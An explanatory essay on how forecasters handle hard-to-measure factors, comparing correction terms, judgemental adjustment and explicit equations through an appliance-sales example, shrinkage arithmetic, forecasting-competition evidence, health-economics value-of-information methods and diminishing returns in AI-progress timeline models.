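# Hard-to-Measure Factors in Forecasting Models: Explicit Terms or Adjustment by Judgement

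## What a forecasting model leaves out, and what can be done about it

A quantitative forecasting model is a set of equations that turns numbers about the present into numbers about the future. Retailers use such models to plan stock, central banks to project inflation, and climate scientists to project temperature. A small group of researchers uses them to estimate when AI systems will take over particular kinds of work. Every model leaves things out, and most omissions do little harm. The difficult cases are influences that probably matter but nobody can measure well. Modellers have to decide how to treat these influences, and the choice affects both the forecast and how far other people can check it.

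Suppose a company has sold 10,000 units of a new kitchen appliance, and total sales to date are growing by 10% a month. A model forecasts the total number of units sold after t months as N(t) = 10,000 × (1 + g)^t. The 10,000 is the model's input, and the growth rate g is a parameter, a number the forecaster has to set before using the equation. With g at 10%, the model output, meaning the forecast before anyone adjusts it, is about 98,500 units after two years.

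Nobody knows g exactly, so forecasters often use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws g at random from a range, say 7% to 13%, runs the model, records the result, and repeats this thousands of times. In this case the results fall between about 51,000 and 188,000 units. The median is the middle result, and the 80% interval is the range that holds the central 80% of results.

However, all those runs use the same equation. If each household needs only one appliance, and only 100,000 households will ever want one, sales must slow as the buyers run out. This saturation is a dynamic, a process that changes the path of the thing being forecast. The model leaves it out, so no draw of g produces the slowdown, and even a wide simulated range doesn't account for it.

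### Two models of AI progress

Forecasters have argued about omissions of this kind most openly over two models of AI progress. The first is the April 2025 timelines model that accompanied the AI 2027 scenario. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) and forecasters from the group FutureSearch estimated when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder. They defined this as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The company would have to be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

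One of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods extends a trend in time horizon, a measure developed by the AI evaluation group METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the AI completes at a stated success rate. The method starts from a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Their other method starts from the date when AI would reach a near-maximal score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the months needed to get from there to real work at an AI company. Lifland's median was 2027 by the first method and 2028 by the second.

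In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this model with the AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so capable that a company would rather lose its human coders than stop using AI for coding. Later milestones include the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes all human researchers obsolete, and end with superintelligence. The model's central quantity is effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If better algorithms give the same performance from half the computation, effective compute doubles even without new chips.

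At first, the model used time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added company revenue and coding uplift as alternatives. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI help multiplies software engineers' output. Kokotajlo estimated it at 2 for the leading companies at that time.

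Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's estimates to imply that AI was already speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Even the model's most aggressive August forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

### What makes a dynamic hard to measure

In the appliance example, saturation has barely begun. A product that would grow by 10% a month in an untouched market would now be growing by about 9% if the ceiling is 100,000 buyers, and by 9.9% if it is a million. Ordinary month-to-month variation would hide the difference, so the sales record gives almost no help in choosing between the two ceilings. Models of AI progress have the same problem with the automation of research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in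 ~2032* (2026) describes a simpler model related to the AI Futures Model. Its author wanted to test the model on the years before 2026 but concluded that this was probably not feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025 and automation is the main effect in the model.

Sometimes the process has been under way for a while but there are few observations of it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) discusses METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and for many of the long ones it had guessed the human completion time instead of measuring it.

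More data would not fix a poor proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one of interest but tracks it badly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

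Lines of code have a similar weakness as a measure of research. The AI company Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimates that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI sped up nothing else, a researcher's total output would have risen by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The overall pace of progress, which also depends on computing power, would have risen by a factor of about 1.8. Even 2.8 may be too high, since AI may write more lines for the same function. Asking people directly is no more reliable. In a METR trial described by Kwa, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%.

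A fourth difficulty is that forecasters can disagree about a definition. Lifland and Jurkovic each estimated the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median was 10 years, with an 80% interval from 1 month to 1,200 years; Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months. Better measurements of today's systems would not settle this, because the two forecasters disagreed about what level of ability a long time horizon would indicate. By August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* expressed doubt that any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

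These difficulties can grow as the thing being forecast advances. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the AI capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Five treatments

The most thorough response is explicit inclusion, which gives the dynamic its own equation or parameter. The appliance forecaster adds a ceiling K, the number of households that will ever buy, and replaces the original equation with a standard saturation curve:

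N(t) = K / (1 + (K/10,000 − 1) × (1 + g)^(−t))

With K at 100,000 and g still at 10%, the two-year forecast falls from 98,500 to about 52,000 units, and the three-year forecast is 77,000. The forecaster now needs a value for K. If no survey provides one, the forecaster has to guess a range for K, as with g, and the simulation's result will depend on that guess.

A less visible method is to adjust another parameter to account for the missing dynamic. The forecaster keeps the original equation but enters 7% growth instead of the observed 10%, to allow for the market filling up. The two-year forecast is then about 51,000, almost the same as with the ceiling. The three-year forecast is 114,000, which is more appliances than there are buyers. A lower growth rate can match the effect of saturation at one date, but the curve still has the wrong shape. The AI Futures Project did this in August 2026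 in the part of its model that extrapolates revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the project set current growth at five- to sevenfold, partly to allow for influences on revenue that the model does not contain.

A correction term is a written, numerical allowance for what the model omits, added without modelling its cause. The appliance forecaster might leave the equation and the 10% alone and add the line "less 40%, for saturation and anything else not modelled", which gives about 59,000 units. Lifland and Jurkovic used a similar term in their second method. After listing the gaps they could name between RE-Bench and real work, such as handling large codebases or working without feedback, they added one more for "unknown unknowns". Lifland gave it a median of 5.5 months and an 80% interval from 1 to 30 months. The simulation included it alongside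 the named gaps, so it widened the range of results as well as moving the median.

An intuitive adjustment uses no formula. A sales manager looks at the 98,500, thinks about how many kitchens have room for another appliance, and puts 65,000 in the plan. Businesses do this routinely. *Judgmental adjustments*, in the OTexts forecasting textbook, gives promotions, holidays and large sporting events as typical reasons. The result is an all-things-considered forecast, the forecaster's final view after adjusting the model's output. The AI forecasters publish one too. For instance, in December 2025 Lifland moved the model's median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032.

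An adjustment and a correction term can produce the same number at first, but they differ when the forecast has to be updated. If next month's data raise the growth estimate to 12%, anyone can reapply the 40% deduction and get 91,000, but only the manager can redo the manager's adjustment.

The last option is to omit the factor, which still amounts to making a definite assumption about it. Leaving the ceiling out, for example, gives the same forecast as including it and setting K to infinity. If the forecaster writes "this forecast assumes an unlimited supply of buyers", a reader who knows the market can adjust the result accordingly. METR's simplified model comes with a list of its omissions, which include the effects of AI on the wider economy and the skill of choosing good experiments. Nobody can adjust for an unstated omission, and often the forecaster hasn't noticed it. The AI 2027 model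 left out diminishing returns to software research, the tendency of each further gain to need more effort than the one before. Its equations implied that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research work, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* admits, "We didn't realize this implicit assumption."

Forecasters who combine these treatments risk counting the same factor twice. If an analyst lowers g to 7% to allow for saturation and the manager, unaware of this, cuts the result by a third for the same reason, the plan ends up at 34,000.

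### Simplicity, predictive effect and transparency

Choosing among the treatments means trading three things against each other, and each of them can be defined closely enough to check.

A model is simpler the fewer parameters somebody has to set. The original appliance model has one, the growth rate. Adding either a ceiling or a correction term makes it two. By the same count, the AI Futures Model had 33 parameters in its first version, and METR's simplified model has 8. An intuitive adjustment adds none, but that makes it look simpler than it is, because the manager still has to do the work mentally.

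Predictive effect is how much a model's output changes when the forecaster adds the dynamic, or changes its strength, and holds everything else fixed. Modellers measure it by sensitivity analysis, changing one assumption at a time. A ceiling of 100,000 buyers lowers the two-year forecast by 46,000 units, while a ceiling of a million lowers it by only 8,000. A forecaster who is sure that the market has at least a million buyers could reasonably leave saturation out of a two-year plan, though not out of a ten-year one. Lifland and Jurkovic also had to estimate a ceiling, because nobody knew the highest possible score on RE-Bench. They drew it from a distribution centred on 2.0 and found that a change of 0.25 moved the date of near-maximal scores by around half a year. Including a dynamic with a large predictive effect does not necessarily make a forecast more accurate, because a badly guessed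 ceiling can move the forecast a long way in the wrong direction.

People often confuse two kinds of transparency. A calculation is transparent if an outsider can use the published material to reproduce the result, then change an assumption and see the effect. The forecaster's reasons are transparent if the outsider can find out why each number has its value and what evidence would change it.

A forecast can have either property without the other. The manager who writes "a trade survey suggests that about 100,000 households have room for one" has given a reason that anyone can challenge, but no reader could derive 65,000 from it. If a forecaster instead lowers the growth rate to allow for saturation, anyone can repeat the calculation with 7%, but unless a note explains the figure, nobody can tell that sales were growing at 10%.

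The AI Futures Model does very well on the first property. It runs on a public website where visitors can enter their own parameter values, and its authors defend modelling as a way to weigh considerations "transparently and explicitly" instead of in their heads. They also say that only some of the values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The website shows what follows from a guessed value but cannot supply grounds for it. The final forecasts have the same limit. When a reader asked why Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the Automated Coder at different times, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project listed the parameters on which they differed. The forecaster thought the biggest difference outside the parameters was "a pure vibes-level difference" about how far progress in coding agents would carry.

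## When adding a factor makes a forecast more accurate

A poor estimate of a real influence, such as a badly guessed ceiling on appliance sales, can make a forecast less accurate than leaving the influence out. Statisticians compare the two forecasts by expected squared error, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, averaged over all the ways the data could have turned out.

### The basic rule

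The outcome y is the sum m + b + e, where m is the part the model already gets right, b is the effect of the factor in question, and e is unpredictable noise that averages zero.

A forecaster who leaves the factor out predicts m and makes an error of b + e, so the expected squared error is b² plus the variance of the noise. A forecaster who includes the factor adds an estimate of b. If that estimate is right on average and has a standard error of s (roughly, its typical distance from the truth), the expected squared error is s² plus the same noise variance. Including the factor therefore lowers the expected squared error only if b² is greater than s², which means the effect must be larger than its standard error.

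Suppose a promotion adds 2 percentage points to a product's growth, and the company can estimate this effect from its records with a standard error of 3 points. Leaving the promotion out of the model adds 2² = 4 to the forecast's expected squared error, while including the estimate adds 3² = 9, so the forecast is more accurate without it even though the promotion works. With a standard error this large, about one estimate in four would have the wrong sign, and another one in four would be more than double the true effect.

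This is a lower threshold than the usual test of statistical significance, which requires an estimate to be at least about twice its standard error. An estimate of 4 with a standard error of 3 fails that test. But if the true effect is also 4, leaving the factor out adds 16 to the expected squared error, while including it adds 9.

Whether adding a factor helps also depends on how much data there is. The variance of an estimate is normally inversely proportional to the number of observations, so four times as many records would reduce the standard error from 3 to 1.5. Including the promotion would then add 2.25 to the expected squared error, less than the 4 added by leaving it out, even though the promotion's effect is the same.

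### Including part of an estimate

The forecaster can also add only a fraction w of the estimate, which statisticians call shrinkage. The cost is then

w²s² + (1 − w)²b²

The first term comes from the error in the estimate and the second from the part of the effect still missing. With b = 2 and s = 3, their sum is smallest when w = b²/(b² + s²) = 4/13. The first term is then about 0.85 and the second about 1.92, for a total of about 2.8, compared with 4 if the factor is omitted and 9 if it is included in full.

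The best fraction of the estimate to include is always more than zero and less than one, because the squared error from omission depends on the square of the fraction left out, and the added variance depends on the square of the fraction included. Including 10% of the estimate instead of none reduces the squared error from omission by 19%, from 4 to 3.24, and adds only 1% of the estimate's variance, or 0.09. Similarly, including 90% instead of all of it removes 19% of the variance and brings back only 1% of the squared error from omission.

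The best fraction depends on b, which the forecaster is trying to find out. Using the estimate in place of b would usually make the fraction too large. In the example, the square of the true effect is 4, but the square of the estimate averages 13 because it also contains the estimation error.

The missing information has to come from a prior belief, a view of the effect's likely size formed before looking at these data. If earlier promotions had effects scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best fraction is 2²/(2² + 3²), which is again 4/13. If those effects were scattered around 5 instead, the forecaster should pull the estimate towards 5.

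A mistaken prior makes forecasts less accurate. With the fraction fixed at 4/13 and the standard error at 3, shrinkage beats both omitting the factor and using the full estimate when the true effect is between about 1.3 and 4.1. If the true effect is 6, shrinkage has an expected squared error of about 18, twice that of the full estimate.

Forecasters routinely use a mild form of shrinkage called damping, which reduces a trend's estimated growth towards zero as the forecast goes further out. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) recommends damping when the trend is uncertain. MIT's *When should data scientists try a new technique?* describes the c-value, a measure that is meant to show from the data at hand whether extra information is likely to help. Researchers applied it to estimates of violent crime in small districts. Adding each district's non-violent crime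 figures improved the estimates. Adding violent crime in neighbouring districts as well was unlikely to improve them further, though the researchers did not rule out a gain.

### When the parameter is a guess

Forecasters have no data on many of the dynamics in a model of AI progress, so they can't calculate a standard error and instead enter a guess, g. If the true effect is b, including the guess adds a squared error of (b − g)². This is better than omitting the factor if the guess has the right sign and is less than twice the size of the true effect. For a true effect of 2, any guess between 0 and 4 is an improvement. A forecaster who is confident of the direction but not the size therefore has a reason to guess low.

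Forecasters can't use their own beliefs to test whether a guess about a factor's effect is good enough to include. Someone who believes the effect is about 2, with a standard deviation of 3, will calculate an expected squared error of 9 if they include it at 2 and 13 if they leave it out. The calculation favours inclusion for any best guess other than zero, however poorly informed. Writing the guess as an equation adds no evidence, so adjusting the final forecast by 2 points on intuition gives the same expected squared error of 9.

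An equation keeps the arithmetic consistent. In the appliance example, the ceiling kept sales below the number of buyers at every date, but the lowered growth rate did not. An equation also lets the effect interact with the rest of the model, which matters most when the effect reinforces itself.

### Effects that compound

Suppose a research group starts out making one unit of progress a year, and each unit it makes raises its speed by 30% of that starting speed. If P is the total so far, next year's total is P + 1 + 0.3P. A model without this feedback adds one unit every year.

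| Years ahead | Without feedback | With feedback | Shift needed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 42.6 | 32.6 |

A forecaster could correct the five-year forecast by adding 4 units, but that would be far too much at two years and far too little at ten. If new funding doubled the starting speed, the five-year correction would have to be about 8 units. A percentage correction would not need to change with the funding, but it would have to rise from 15% at two years to 326% at ten.

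Other events also change the correction. If a chip shortage stops all progress for one year, the group's progress by the tenth year is one unit lower in the model without feedback but 10.6 units lower in the model with it, because the group is a year behind on a steepening path. To find the right correction for each case, the forecaster would have to work through the loop year by year, which amounts to running the equation. AI's effect on the speed of AI research is a loop of this kind. Diminishing returns slow each turn of the loop, so they belong in the equation for the same reason.

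Compounding also increases the error from a bad guess. Suppose each unit of progress raises speed by only 10%. The true ten-year total is 15.9, and the model without feedback is too low by 5.9. A forecaster who guesses 20% gets 26.0, which is too high by 10. For a simple one-off effect, guessing double the true value would produce as large an error as leaving the effect out. Here, any guess above about 16.5% produces a larger ten-year error than leaving the feedback out.

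### Where complexity lost and where it won

In their 2015 review, Green and Armstrong searched for studies that compared simple and complex methods on real forecasts. They also followed up references and asked other researchers for evidence, especially evidence in favour of complexity. They found 97 comparisons in 32 papers. In 81 of the comparisons, the simple method was more accurate than the complex one or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that gave usable numbers, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average.

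| Type of method | Comparisons | Simple better or similar | Extra error from complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending past trends | 62 | 51 | 27.5% |
| Causal models | 23 | 19 | 25.3% |
| Combining forecasts | 8 | 7 | 23.9% |
| Judgement | 4 | 4 | 28.2% |

These figures need some caution because ties count in favour of simplicity, and Green and Armstrong decided for themselves which method in each study was the simple one. They call their assessments crude and do not claim that the review was comprehensive. They also define a method as simple if the people who use the forecast can understand it, regardless of how many parameters or variables it has.

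Some individual studies bear more directly on whether to add a factor. In one, researchers used records of 34 earlier television programmes to forecast the audience shares of 12 sporting events. A regression with one explanatory variable had 37% less error than two regressions with more variables. The basic rule predicts this result when there are too few records to estimate the extra effects well.

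For US presidential elections, however, a study by Graefe found that including more variables made forecasts more accurate. Graefe first took nine established regression models and gave the variables in each one equal weight, instead of weights fitted to past elections. This reduced the error by 5%. Graefe then combined all 27 variables from the nine models into a single equally weighted model, and its error was 48% lower than that of the typical original model. The extra variables helped because the model did not have to estimate a separate weight for each one from a small number of elections. A forecaster who knows the direction of many effects but not their sizes may therefore do better to include them all with equal weights than to estimate weights for only a few.

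Much of the evidence on extending trends comes from the M competitions, a series of contests organised by Spyros Makridakis in which contestants used many methods to forecast the same historical data. In the first, with 1,001 series, the two simplest suitable methods had 34% less error than the average of the more complex ones. One of the simple methods predicted no change apart from seasonal variation, and the other used a weighted average of past values that gave recent ones more weight. The simple methods' advantage was 27% in the second competition and less than 1% in the third. Green and Armstrong suggest that by the third, contestants had learned to enter fewer of the complex methods that had failed badly.

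The review appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of Business Research*, where other forecasters disputed how broadly such results should be applied. A companion article, *Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015), advised forecasters to be conservative and provided a checklist of 28 guidelines. A reply, *Is there a golden rule?* (2015), accepted the main ideas as advice for the average situation but objected to applying them automatically. It argued that no single method of extending trends can handle every forecasting problem. In *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series*, Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) studied how a company with many products should choose among methods. According to Green and Armstrong, their results supported giving some methods more weight than others when there is earlier evidence about which work best under the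 given conditions.

In the fourth competition, M4, complex methods clearly succeeded for the first time. It had 100,000 series, and *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that a hybrid of statistical and machine-learning methods won. Its error was close to 10% lower than the benchmark's, which was a combination of standard methods. The runner-up averaged seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method, using a machine-learning algorithm to set the weights. But the six pure machine-learning entries did badly. None beat the benchmark, and only one beat a seasonally adjusted forecast of no change.

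Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods in M4 were combinations of mostly statistical forecasts. Whether that counts for or against simplicity depends partly on how simplicity is defined. Green and Armstrong regard combining forecasts as simple because anyone can understand an average, but Brighton and Gigerenzer disagreed in the same special issue.

*Forecasting with sktime* (2020) later re-ran M4 and qualified the result for machine learning. It found that simple, ready-made machine-learning methods beat the statistical ones on the hourly data and came close to the competition's winner. Hourly records tend to be long, which gives a flexible method more data to learn from. The study also found that simple hybrids could improve the statistical methods.

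In the M5 competition, contestants forecast unit sales at Walmart for 42,840 series, from individual products up to the company as a whole (*M5 accuracy competition*, 2022). They submitted 30,490 forecasts at the most detailed level and added them up for the rest. M5 supplied explanatory variables alongside the sales records, and the series were grouped and correlated with one another (the organisers' preprint of the same title, 2020). This time machine learning won. In *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions’ winners*, Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022) called this strong evidence that complex methods can be more accurate than simple ones, against four decades of results in favour of simplicity. They also noted that it was the first such result and doubted that it would happen again.

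There was some reason to expect it, though. Before the M5 results were known, Bojer and Meldgaard (2020) reviewed forecasting contests on the data-science platform Kaggle and found that neural networks were strong forecasting methods. They used their findings, including those on outside information, to form nine hypotheses about M5.

The basic rule plausibly explains the whole pattern. The effect of a price cut is hard to estimate from a single short series, so the standard error is large and a simple method that ignores the effect forecasts better. With data on thousands of related products, a model can estimate one shared effect with a much smaller standard error, and the added complexity then improves the forecast. By this reasoning, the M5 result gives little reason to expect the same improvement when modelling the automation of research, because there is only one short history and no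 collection of similar cases.

### Valuing an improvement before making it

Health economists often face the same shortage of data. They build models to choose between treatments, but they cannot score these models against outcomes because nobody observes the lifetime costs and benefits of both choices. *When is a model good enough?* (Strong and Oakley, 2014) proposes a way to estimate what a better model could be worth before anyone builds it. Strong and Oakley call this the expected value of model improvement.

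The method starts by splitting the model into its component calculations. For each one, the modeller asks whether it would give the right answer if all its inputs were exactly right. If not, the modeller adds a correction term for the error and uses judgement to set a range of plausible values for it. Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012), in *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*, argue that it is easier to judge the error in one component than in the model's final output. The drawback is that the model needs more terms, and if it repeats every year, each component may need a separate correction for each year.

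A Monte Carlo simulation then draws both the ordinary inputs and the corrections from their ranges. The last step is to calculate how much better the decision would be, on average, if somebody could learn the true corrections before choosing:

value = E[ the best option's expected benefit once the corrections are known ] − the best option's expected benefit now

The E stands for an average over the possible corrections. Suppose the appliance company must decide whether to build a second factory. Depending on how saturated the market is, the factory would gain £5 million or lose £3 million, with equal probability. The average is a gain of £1 million, so the company would build. If it could learn the outcome first, it would build only when the factory would make a gain, and would gain £2.5 million on average. Learning about saturation is therefore worth up to £1.5 million. If the two possible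 outcomes were instead gains of £5 million and £1 million, the company would build either way, and the information would be worth nothing even if it changed the sales forecast a lot.

When no decision depends on the forecast, the modeller can instead use squared error, as in the basic rule. *A guide to Value of Information methods for prioritising research* (2019) shows that the value of learning a term is then the variance in the output that the term explains.

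Strong (2012), in *Managing Structural Uncertainty in Health Economic Decision Models*, applied the variance version to a model of exercise on prescription. The original model estimated a net benefit of £247 per person. Strong added 48 correction terms, each with a standard deviation of 5% of the quantity it corrected. Together, these terms contributed twice as much uncertainty to the result as the model's ordinary inputs. Almost all of their contribution came from the terms for the share of people in each state of health, and the pattern held when Strong halved or doubled the ranges.

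That result showed which part of the model to rebuild. Strong replaced the original assumption, that the share of people who kept exercising stayed constant, with a yearly drop-out in which about half of those exercising in one year continue into the next, so about 6% remain after four more years. The estimated benefit fell from £247 to £71. The correction terms had widened the range of results but left the average at £247, because Strong had centred the important ones on zero. The drop-out equation lowered the average because it assumed a change in one direction, with fewer people still exercising each year. The figure of one half came from an informal discussion with an expert, so the new estimate also rests on a guess.

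Strong applied the decision version to an older model of HIV treatment that compared one drug with a combination of two. In the model, patients move between four states, from early infection to death, in yearly steps over 20 years. Strong considered three omissions in turn and valued the corrections for each.

| What the model leaves out | Value of learning the corrections, per patient | Share of the value of resolving all uncertainty |
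|---|---|---|
| The risk of death rises over time | £7.86 | 2% |
| The combination becomes less effective over time | £110.21 | 33% |
| A patient's earlier states affect later ones | £699.06 | 73% |

For a decision affecting 1,000 patients, a model with a rising risk of death would be worth at most £7,860, probably less than the cost of building it. These values depend heavily on how evenly matched the treatments are. Strong valued a year of life at £12,000, near the point where the two treatments are equally attractive. At £30,000, the combination was almost certainly the better choice and every improvement had negligible value. An earlier analysis, *The Use and Value of Models in Decision Analysis*, had similarly found that, under certain conditions, models in general are worth most when the options look equally good beforehand.

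The results are upper limits because they assume that the improved model would remove the error completely, but a new equation brings new parameters that are also uncertain. The results also depend on the ranges the modeller chose. The £699 for patients' earlier states comes from corrections that Strong deliberately gave wide ranges, to allow for many kinds of error. A large value may therefore reflect wide ranges more than a serious fault in the model. A small value is more informative when the ranges are wide, because even pessimistic assumptions about the omitted factor then give little reason to model it.

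Strong recommends making a model more complex when the correction terms have a large influence and suitable data exist for the new parameters. For many of the disputed dynamics in AI forecasting, the correction terms have a large influence but suitable data are lacking. Giving such a dynamic its own equation moves the uncertainty from a correction term to a parameter but doesn't necessarily reduce it.

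## Diminishing returns as an equation

Nobody has measured well how quickly AI software research gets harder, but several recent forecasting models include the effect anyway, as one parameter in an equation borrowed from economics:

S′ = R × S^(1 − b)

S is software efficiency. It starts at 1 and reaches 5 when researchers can get the same performance from a fifth of the training computation. S′ is the speed at which S rises, in units per year. R is research effort, which combines the work of people and AI systems with the computing power they use for experiments. The last symbol, b, sets how fast research gets harder as software improves. (In the previous section b stood for the size of an omitted effect. Here it has a different meaning.)

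Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

S′/S = R / S^b

If b is 0, S^b is always 1, and a given effort produces the same percentage growth however good the software already is. If b is 0.5, a fourfold improvement in software halves the growth from a given effort, so researchers must double their effort to maintain the old growth rate. If b is 1, they must quadruple it.

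### Where the equation comes from

Paul Romer's 1990 theory of economic growth used the version with b = 0, in which the growth rate of ideas is proportional to the number of researchers. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones pointed out that this did not fit the record, because the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had grown about fivefold since 1950 while economic growth had not sped up. Jones allowed b to be greater than 0. Growth then stays steady only if research effort keeps growing, and the long-run growth rate of S equals the growth rate of R divided by b.

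Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested the idea on particular industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Research effort grew by about 7% a year and chip density by about 35%, so b is about 0.2. For the US economy as a whole, they put b at about 3. Even a small b can make research much harder if the technology improves enough. Chip density rose a few million-fold over those four decades, which multiplied the effort needed by almost 20 even with b at 0.2.

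### What a doubling of effort does

Suppose software efficiency is growing steadily at 5x a year and b is 0.5. Effort must already be growing by a factor of 5^0.5, or about 2.24, every year. Now suppose AI tools arrive and, from then on, make research effort twice what it would otherwise have been.

At first the growth rate doubles as well. After a year, software is about 12 times as efficient as at the start, instead of 5 times, so the researchers are working on a harder problem than they would have faced without the tools. The difficulty, S^0.5, is 1.55 times what it would have been. Twice the effort divided by 1.55 times the difficulty gives growth that is only 29% faster than before. For any later date t, in years:

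extra growth = 1 / (2 × 5^(bt) − 1)

| Years after the doubling | Extra growth, b = 0 | Extra growth, b = 0.5 | Software compared with no doubling, b = 0 | Software compared with no doubling, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | same | same |
| 1 | 100% | 29% | 5 times | 2.4 times |
| 2 | 100% | 11% | 25 times | 3.2 times |
| 3 | 100% | 5% | 125 times | 3.7 times |
| Long run | 100% | 0% | no limit | 4 times |

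If b is above 0, the extra growth fades once the difficulty has also doubled, which happens when S is ahead of the old schedule by a factor of 2^(1/b). For b = 0.5, that factor is 4. If S grows 5x a year, a fourfold lead is worth about ten months of progress, and the lead never gets longer than that. If b = 0, the researchers gain another full year on the old schedule every year.

The difference affects forecast dates. Suppose a milestone needs software 625 times as efficient as today's, which would take four years at 5x a year. The last column of the table below shows how long it would take if effort doubled now.

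| b | Yearly growth in effort needed for steady 5x growth | Extra growth after one year | Lasting gain in software | Years to the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% | no limit | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.6x | 45% | 10 times | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.2x | 29% | 4 times | 3.2 |
| 1 | 5x | 11% | 2 times | 3.6 |

In this example, a rough guess at b is better than leaving it out. If the true value is 0.3 and the forecaster enters 1, the predicted date is about 0.7 years too late. Leaving b out makes the date 0.8 years too early, and the error from leaving it out is larger if the true value is higher.

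### The assumption in the AI 2027 model

Leaving out diminishing returns, as the AI 2027 timelines model did, is the same as setting b to 0. The model multiplied the growth rate of software by the speed-up from AI, which looks like plain arithmetic, so the assumption was easy to miss. Suitable equations were available in Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and in *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the economy that the research group Epoch AI released a month before AI 2027.

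AI 2027's timelines model had no parameter for diminishing returns, but the project's separate takeoff model, which covered the period after the superhuman coder, had one. The team estimated that parameter crudely, by working backwards from its guess at how long human researchers would need to reach the next milestone.

The authors disclosed the mistake in December 2025, when they published the replacement model. The new model cannot run until somebody chooses a value for b, so the same assumption could no longer go unnoticed. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also compares the two models' dates for a superhuman coder. With median parameters and a time horizon trend that steepens over time, the old model gave January 2027 and the new one gave December 2031. The authors split the five-year difference as follows.

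| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Weaker effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for the time horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Treating computing power for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |

Diminishing returns are one of two causes behind the first row, so they account for less than two of the five years. The other cause is that AIs that fall short of a superhuman coder speed up research less in the new model. In the old model, an AI halfway to that milestone, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, provided half of the final speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If a superhuman coder would make research five times as fast, an AI at the halfway point would make it about 2.2 times as fast. The new model's intermediate values are much lower. About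 half of that gap came from a bug in the old model and half from an optimistic choice of interpolation method.

The two causes also interact, because a larger b matters only if AI is adding to research effort, and matters more the more AI adds. A forecaster who lowered the speed-ups before introducing b would probably have attributed less of the delay to diminishing returns than one who introduced b first.

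The authors wrote that improvements to their modelling had changed their views more than new evidence had, but those improvements did not bring the forecast closer to their current view. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project expected the intelligence explosion in 2027, close to the old model's date for a superhuman coder. This does not justify setting b = 0. In the old model, an assumption that made progress too fast may have partly offset others that made it too slow, so correcting that assumption alone could have made the forecast worse.

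### Estimating b

In Jones's theory, b is the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of software efficiency. Both are hard to measure for AI.

Effort is usually a count of researchers, which leaves out the computing power they use and the work AI does for them. If AI has been adding to effort, then effort has grown faster than the count and the estimate of b is too low. The AI Futures Project made a related correction to its model in August 2026. It had treated today's rate of progress as the rate people would achieve without AI, and it replaced this approximation because it was becoming less and less accurate.

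How software is measured makes an even larger difference. METR's simplified model, which uses the same equation, assumes that research staff double every year and that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. With the midpoints of its other ranges, effort grows about 2.24-fold a year before any automation. METR also assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026, which gives a b of 0.5.

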